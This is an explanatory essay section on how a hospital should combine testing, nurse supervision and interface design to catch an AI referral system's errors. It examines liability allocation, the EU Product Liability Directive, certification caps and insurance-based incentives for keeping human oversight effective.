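The table adds costs to the hospital example, and all its figures are invented. Testing and repairs cost $400,000 a year, nurses cost $1 million, a better screen costs $100,000, and each uncaught error does $5,000 of harm.

| Precautions | Uncaught errors | Harm | Cost of precautions | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | $5.0 million | $0 | $5.0 million |
| Testing | 500 | $2.5 million | $0.4 million | $2.9 million |
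| Nurses | 400 | $2.0 million | $1.0 million | $3.0 million |
| Testing and nurses | 200 | $1.0 million | $1.4 million | $2.4 million |
| Nurses and a better screen | 200 | $1.0 million | $1.1 million | $2.1 million |
| All three | 100 | $0.5 million | $1.5 million | $2.0 million |

Testing avoids $6.25 of harm per dollar spent if the hospital has no other precaution, but only $1.25 if it already has nurses and a good screen. The screen avoids $10 per dollar once there are nurses to use it, and nothing without them. Which precaution gives the best value therefore depends on what is already in place.

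All three together have the lowest total cost, but by a small margin. If testing made the nurses relax, so that they caught 70% of errors instead of 80%, the total would rise to $2.25 million, and the hospital would do better to skip the testing. Testing alone would be cheapest if nurses wrongly overturned 1% of correct decisions and each mistake cost $100, because every option with nurses would then cost about $1 million more.

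### Do people take more risks when they feel safer?

Economists call this tendency risk compensation. In 1975 Sam Peltzman argued that American car safety rules of the 1960s had not reduced road deaths, because protected drivers took more risks. Fewer people died inside cars, but more pedestrians died. In a trial in Munich in the 1980s, taxis with anti-lock brakes had about as many accidents as taxis without them, and the drivers with anti-lock brakes took bends more sharply.

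Later research on seat belts found much less compensation. Alma Cohen and Liran Einav (2003) compared American states as seat belt use rose. They found no significant evidence that people drove more carelessly, and belts reduced deaths overall, though by less than the government had estimated.

A driver notices better brakes at every bend and can use them to arrive sooner, whereas a seat belt makes no difference to an ordinary trip. By that reasoning, nurses would relax their vigilance more if managers told them about a certificate and also pressed them to work faster, though the road studies can't show how much more.

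Once the system makes half as many errors, each hour of reading catches half as many, so the hospital might reasonably employ fewer nurses to do the reading. But because patients suffer most of the extra harm, the hospital is likely to cut too many, as Uber did when it removed the second employee from its test cars.

### The hierarchy of controls

Safety engineers rank precautions by how little they depend on people behaving well. The table applies the usual five-level ranking to the hospital.

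| Level | General meaning | At the hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Elimination | Remove the hazard | Keep letters that mention a lump away from the AI system |
| Substitution | Use something less dangerous | Let the system move patients up the queue but never down |
| Engineering controls | Build in a barrier | Stop a nurse from closing a case until she has selected the sentence that supports it |
| Administrative controls | Change how people work | Have nurses review classifications, and train them |
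| Protective equipment | Shield the person at risk | No close equivalent; perhaps tell patients to phone if they hear nothing within two weeks |

Human supervision comes fourth, below forcing functions, which fits the evidence on vigilance and on wartime cockpits. Certification isn't on the list because a hospital uses a certificate to learn how well someone else has controlled a hazard, not to control the hazard itself.

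The ranking ignores cost and can be misleading when the AI system replaces something worse. Suppose nurses working alone would misfile 2% of letters and the system 0.1%. If nurses handled the region's 20,000 cancer referrals instead of the system, they would misfile about 400, compared with the system's 20. Letting the system move patients up the queue but not down avoids that problem, though the urgent clinic would need more appointments.

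### Who can prevent the accident most cheaply?

The legal scholar Guido Calabresi proposed that the cost of an accident should fall on the party that could have avoided it most cheaply, often called the least-cost avoider. Htin applies this idea to AI in *Redefining the Standard of Human Oversight for AI Negligence*, arguing that a developer can make a system understandable for less than its users would together spend supervising an opaque one.

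Sharing liability equally can leave nobody with a reason to act. Suppose a fault causes $500,000 of harm a year. The maker could repair it for $300,000, or the hospital could catch the errors with extra nurses for $400,000. If a court splits the loss equally, each side saves only $250,000 by acting, so neither does. If the maker bears the whole loss, it makes the repair. If fifty hospitals use the product, the same $300,000 repair covers all of them, while extra nurses would cost $20 million.

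Each side may also assume that the other is taking care. Uber's software held back emergency braking because the operator was supposed to take over, while the operator behaved as though the car could drive safely without her. A hospital may cut nurses because its system is certified, when the certifier may have assumed the nurses would be there.

Making the maker pay for everything would remove the hospital's reason to employ enough nurses. A negligence rule can deal with this by setting a standard for each party, so that whoever falls short pays. Kretschmer, Kretschmer and colleagues (2024), in *The risks of risk-based AI regulation*, also want to divide liability between developers and deployers. Their division depends on how often a system is deployed and where the source of harm lies, for example in its data or retraining. At the hospital, a sensible division might look like this:

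| What went wrong | Who could usually prevent it most cheaply |
|---|---|
| The system misreads a common kind of letter | The maker |
| The screen hides the sentence that matters | The maker |
| Nurses have too little time for each letter | The hospital |
| The hospital uses the system on letters it was not built for | The hospital, if the maker stated the limits clearly |
| A rested nurse with enough time ignores an obvious error | The nurse, with the hospital answering for her |

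Htin would go further and presume that a developer was negligent whenever its system caused unexplained harm, unless the developer could show that it had followed a recognised standard. Victims would then not have to explain a neural network's behaviour. But one of the standards Htin suggests, ISO/IEC 42001, sets no maximum error rate, so a developer with good paperwork could escape liability even if its system was bad.

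Htin also argues that if an AI system finds tumours no doctor can see, the burden of checking it is practically infinite. That seems too strong, because a doctor who can't see the tumour may still be able to order another scan. A court can then use the Hand test to weigh the cost of that scan against the harm from a missed tumour.

### The supervisor as a moral crumple zone

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish used the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame when an automated system fails, despite having had little control over it. The term refers to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside.

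Htin's main example is the operator in the Tempe crash. Prosecutors charged her with negligent homicide, and she later pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years' probation. They brought no charges against Uber, which reached a civil settlement with the victim's family. Uber had switched off the Volvo's automatic emergency braking during automated driving and left the operator to work alone.

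The operator had broken a company rule and could probably have avoided the collision, so she was not simply a scapegoat. But other operators had broken the same rule, and punishing one of them does little to prevent the next accident if the job stays the same. Uber's later changes made the job safer.

Htin describes a harder case, in which a social worker uses a program that predicts risks to children. People blame her for ignoring the data if she overrides the program and a child is hurt, but they also blame her if she follows it and it discriminates. She will probably choose whichever course is easier to defend, which may not be the one she thinks is right.

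Civil law usually limits what such a person must pay, because employers are generally liable for their employees' negligence at work. Criminal charges, professional discipline and public blame still fall on the individual. Before disciplining a nurse for a missed error, a hospital should check how often her colleagues miss similar ones. If most of them do, the design of the job or the screen is probably at fault.

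### What the new EU Product Liability Directive changes

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853*, known as the Product Liability Directive, treats software as a product. A software maker must compensate people for death, injury and some other damage that a defect causes, even if the maker was not negligent. EU states must put the directive into national law by 9 December 2026, and it covers products that first go on sale or into use from that date.

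A patient whose cancer spreads during a four-month wait normally has to prove that the referral system was defective, that she suffered damage, and that the defect caused the damage. But if she shows that the system broke a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent that kind of harm, the court must presume that the system was defective. If her injury is typical of such a defect, the court also presumes that the defect caused it. The maker can try to rebut both presumptions.

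A court can also presume a defect if the maker withholds relevant evidence or if the product obviously malfunctioned in normal use. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the patient may only have to show that a defect or causal link is likely.

The directive affects each of the three precautions differently:

- **Certification:** A certificate doesn't exempt the maker. Compliance is a defence only if the legal requirements themselves caused the defect.
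- **Supervision:** A nurse's mistake doesn't reduce what the maker owes the patient for a defective system, though the maker may be able to recover part of the money from the hospital under national law.
- **Interface design:** Courts must consider a product's design, instructions and reasonably foreseeable use. A patient could argue that tired nurses are foreseeable and that a confusing screen is therefore a defect.

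While the manufacturer controls the software, it also remains responsible for faulty updates and for failing to supply updates needed for safety. A hospital that develops its own referral system counts as the manufacturer.

The AI Act's requirements for a system like the hospital's don't apply until August 2028. Until then, a patient who wanted to use the presumption would have to rely on a breach of other safety rules, such as medical-device law. The presumption also covers only requirements for the product. If the hospital employs too few nurses, that doesn't make the software defective, and the patient would have to sue the hospital under ordinary national law.

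The European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive in 2022 to make such claims easier to prove, but withdrew it in 2025. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that members of the European Parliament argued in October 2026 about reviving it. Socialists and Greens wanted a new liability law, while the centre-right's Arba Kokalari said the AI Act already provided a full rulebook. The centre-right's position addresses the demand for prevention better than the demand for compensation, since a fine under the AI Act doesn't compensate an injured patient.

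The new directive also doesn't cover money lost without injury or property damage. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) reports that JPMorgan leaves an AI agent's losses to the customer, and the directive wouldn't change that. Harm during development may not be covered either, because a maker is exempt if it never put the product on the market or into service. Jahangir (2026), in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, notes that recent incidents with AI agents have raised the question of who is responsible for harm during testing.

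Germany is ahead of Austria in putting the new EU product liability directive into national law. Germany's parliament passed its law in October, according to the press release *Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026). Austria's government had still not sent a bill to parliament by 4 December, according to Januschewsky's *Neue Produkthaftung* (2026). An EU directive generally can't create duties between private parties until a state puts it into national law, so an injured Austrian may have to wait for the new rights.

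### Should certified makers pay less?

Some proposals would reward certification by limiting what a certified company can owe after an accident. In *Catastrophic Liability*, Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025) take the idea from the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which caps the American nuclear industry's liability for an accident at the maximum insurance available to it. They argue that compulsory certification of frontier AI faces political obstacles, and that a cap would persuade developers to accept strict standards voluntarily. They concede that a cap on liability does not limit the risk itself.

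A cap on liability can make useful precautions unprofitable. Suppose an accident would cause $100 million in harm and has a 1% chance of happening each year. A precaution that costs $200,000 a year halves that chance, preventing $500,000 of expected harm a year. A maker with unlimited liability would take the precaution. If liability were capped at $10 million, the maker would not take it, because it would reduce the maker's expected liability by only $50,000 a year.

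A certifier can only require precautions it knows about, whereas full liability gives the maker a reason to act on dangers nobody outside the company has noticed. A cap on liability is also worth most to makers with the riskiest products, so it may attract the wrong applicants for certification, as TRUSTe's seal apparently did.

The argument for capping liability is stronger when the possible harm exceeds what the company could pay. A maker with $2 million in assets already has a practical cap of roughly that amount, because it can go bankrupt. If certification required it to carry $10 million of insurance, victims would be better off even if the law capped liability at that amount. This argument fits nuclear accidents and perhaps frontier AI, but not a large software company whose referral system delays one patient's treatment.

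For claims under the Product Liability Directive, neither a contract nor national law may cap what a maker owes an injured person. American states have more freedom to limit liability. Htin cites a Texas law that protects developers who follow recognised risk-management frameworks, while California's SB 813 in its final form treats an audit only as evidence. California's approach preserves more of the incentive to take care, because a court can still find that a certified company should have done better.

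### Insurers as inspectors

Unlike many certifiers, an insurer loses money if it trusts a dangerous system, so it has a reason to inspect. It can also reward precautions with a lower premium. The hospital's expected harm falls from $2 million a year to $1 million when the catch rate rises from 60% to 80%. If the premium reflected that difference, a $100,000 screen would pay for itself many times over. Htin adds that insurers see claims from many companies and can spot patterns that one company would miss or hide.

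According to *Insuring the Fallback* (Bauer, 2026), insurers began adding exclusions for generative AI to general liability policies in January 2026, while specialised policies appeared with limits of at least $10 million per organisation. In Germany, the notice *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht* (2026) warned insurance brokers that the new product liability law could leave gaps in businesses' cover.

An insurance exclusion for AI accidents makes a company bear its own losses, which may encourage care if the company can afford them. If it can't, victims may go unpaid. Insurance with safety conditions would do more for safety. For example, an insurer could require a hospital to plant errors every three months for its nurses to catch, and raise the premium if they caught too few.

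### A pledge to prove that people can still catch errors

*Insuring the Fallback* presents a mathematical model of how a company could prove that its staff can still catch an AI system's mistakes. Clients can't judge this from finished work, because the AI system makes everyone's work look good. The company could instead promise to pay for errors, which costs less for a company with skilled staff than for one without.

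Suppose the hospital hires a contractor to supply its nurses, and the contractor promises $5,000 for every misfiled referral that someone can prove. In Bauer's illustrative figures, skilled staff catch 83.8% of errors, unskilled staff catch 17.3%, and 60% of the missed errors can be proved. With 1,000 errors a year, the promise would cost a skilled contractor about $490,000 and an unskilled one about $2.5 million. Only the skilled contractor can easily afford it, so the offer suggests to the hospital that the contractor's staff are skilled.

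Insurance can weaken this signal. If an insurer pays 90% of the claims and charges every contractor the same premium, the difference between the two contractors' costs falls from about $2 million to $200,000. Promising ten times as much per error would only restore the original difference. Bauer concludes that more insurance makes the promise more informative only if the insurer audits the staff and sets the premium accordingly.

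The model also suggests that insurers will audit too little. An insurer that charges everyone an average premium profits from the skilled contractor, who makes few claims, and an audit would end that profit. But the model takes pricing methods as given, whereas a rival insurer might audit the skilled contractor and win its business with a lower premium.

Other assumptions matter more for safety. The model depends on a client who will pay extra for skill, but patients rarely choose who checks their referral letters. It also depends on errors being discovered, but a patient may never learn that her letter was misfiled, and the contractor may try to keep her from finding out. Bauer acknowledges that no study has measured how the catch rate changes with practice, and that companies might settle into an arrangement where nobody makes such a promise.

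### Penalties large enough to keep supervision effective

*Doctrine as a Fixed Point*, the second of Bauer's models, concerns how large a promised payment courts would enforce. The payment has to exceed the harm because some errors can't be proved. If each error does $5,000 of harm and 85% of errors can be proved, the payment must be about $5,900 to cover the average loss. If the checker relies on the same AI model as the system it checks, and only 51% of errors can be proved, the payment must be about $9,800.

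English courts can refuse to enforce a contractual penalty that is out of all proportion to the other side's legitimate interest. Bauer assumes that they will accept the preservation of human skill as such an interest only where promises to pay such penalties distinguish skilled companies from unskilled ones. The promises do this only if courts enforce large payments, so each condition depends on the other and there are two stable outcomes. In the version for England, courts enforce either payments of up to four times the loss or only the loss itself.

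Insurance can move the market from one outcome to the other. In the model, the dividing line between them is 1.77 times the loss. If insurers withdraw and companies can pay only 1.5 times the loss for three periods, expectations fall to plain compensation and stay there after insurance returns. A one-period withdrawal has no lasting effect.

Bauer, who runs a compliance firm, knows of no court decision on whether preserving human skill counts as a legitimate interest. The figure of four comes from a dispute over a default interest rate. A computer has checked the proofs of part of the model, so the logic of that part is secure, but this check did not test the assumptions about judges. The circularity may also be unrealistic, because the AI Act already requires effective human oversight of high-risk systems. A judge could treat that oversight as a legitimate interest without asking whether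 such promises work in the market.

Companies can also use contract terms that adjust the price. Bauer notes that the English rule applies to payments for breaking a contract, not to these terms. The hospital could therefore pay its contractor a bonus for each planted error the nurses catch. With 1,200 planted errors a year and a bonus of $500 each, raising the catch rate from 60% to 80% would earn the contractor an extra $120,000 a year, enough to pay for the better screen.
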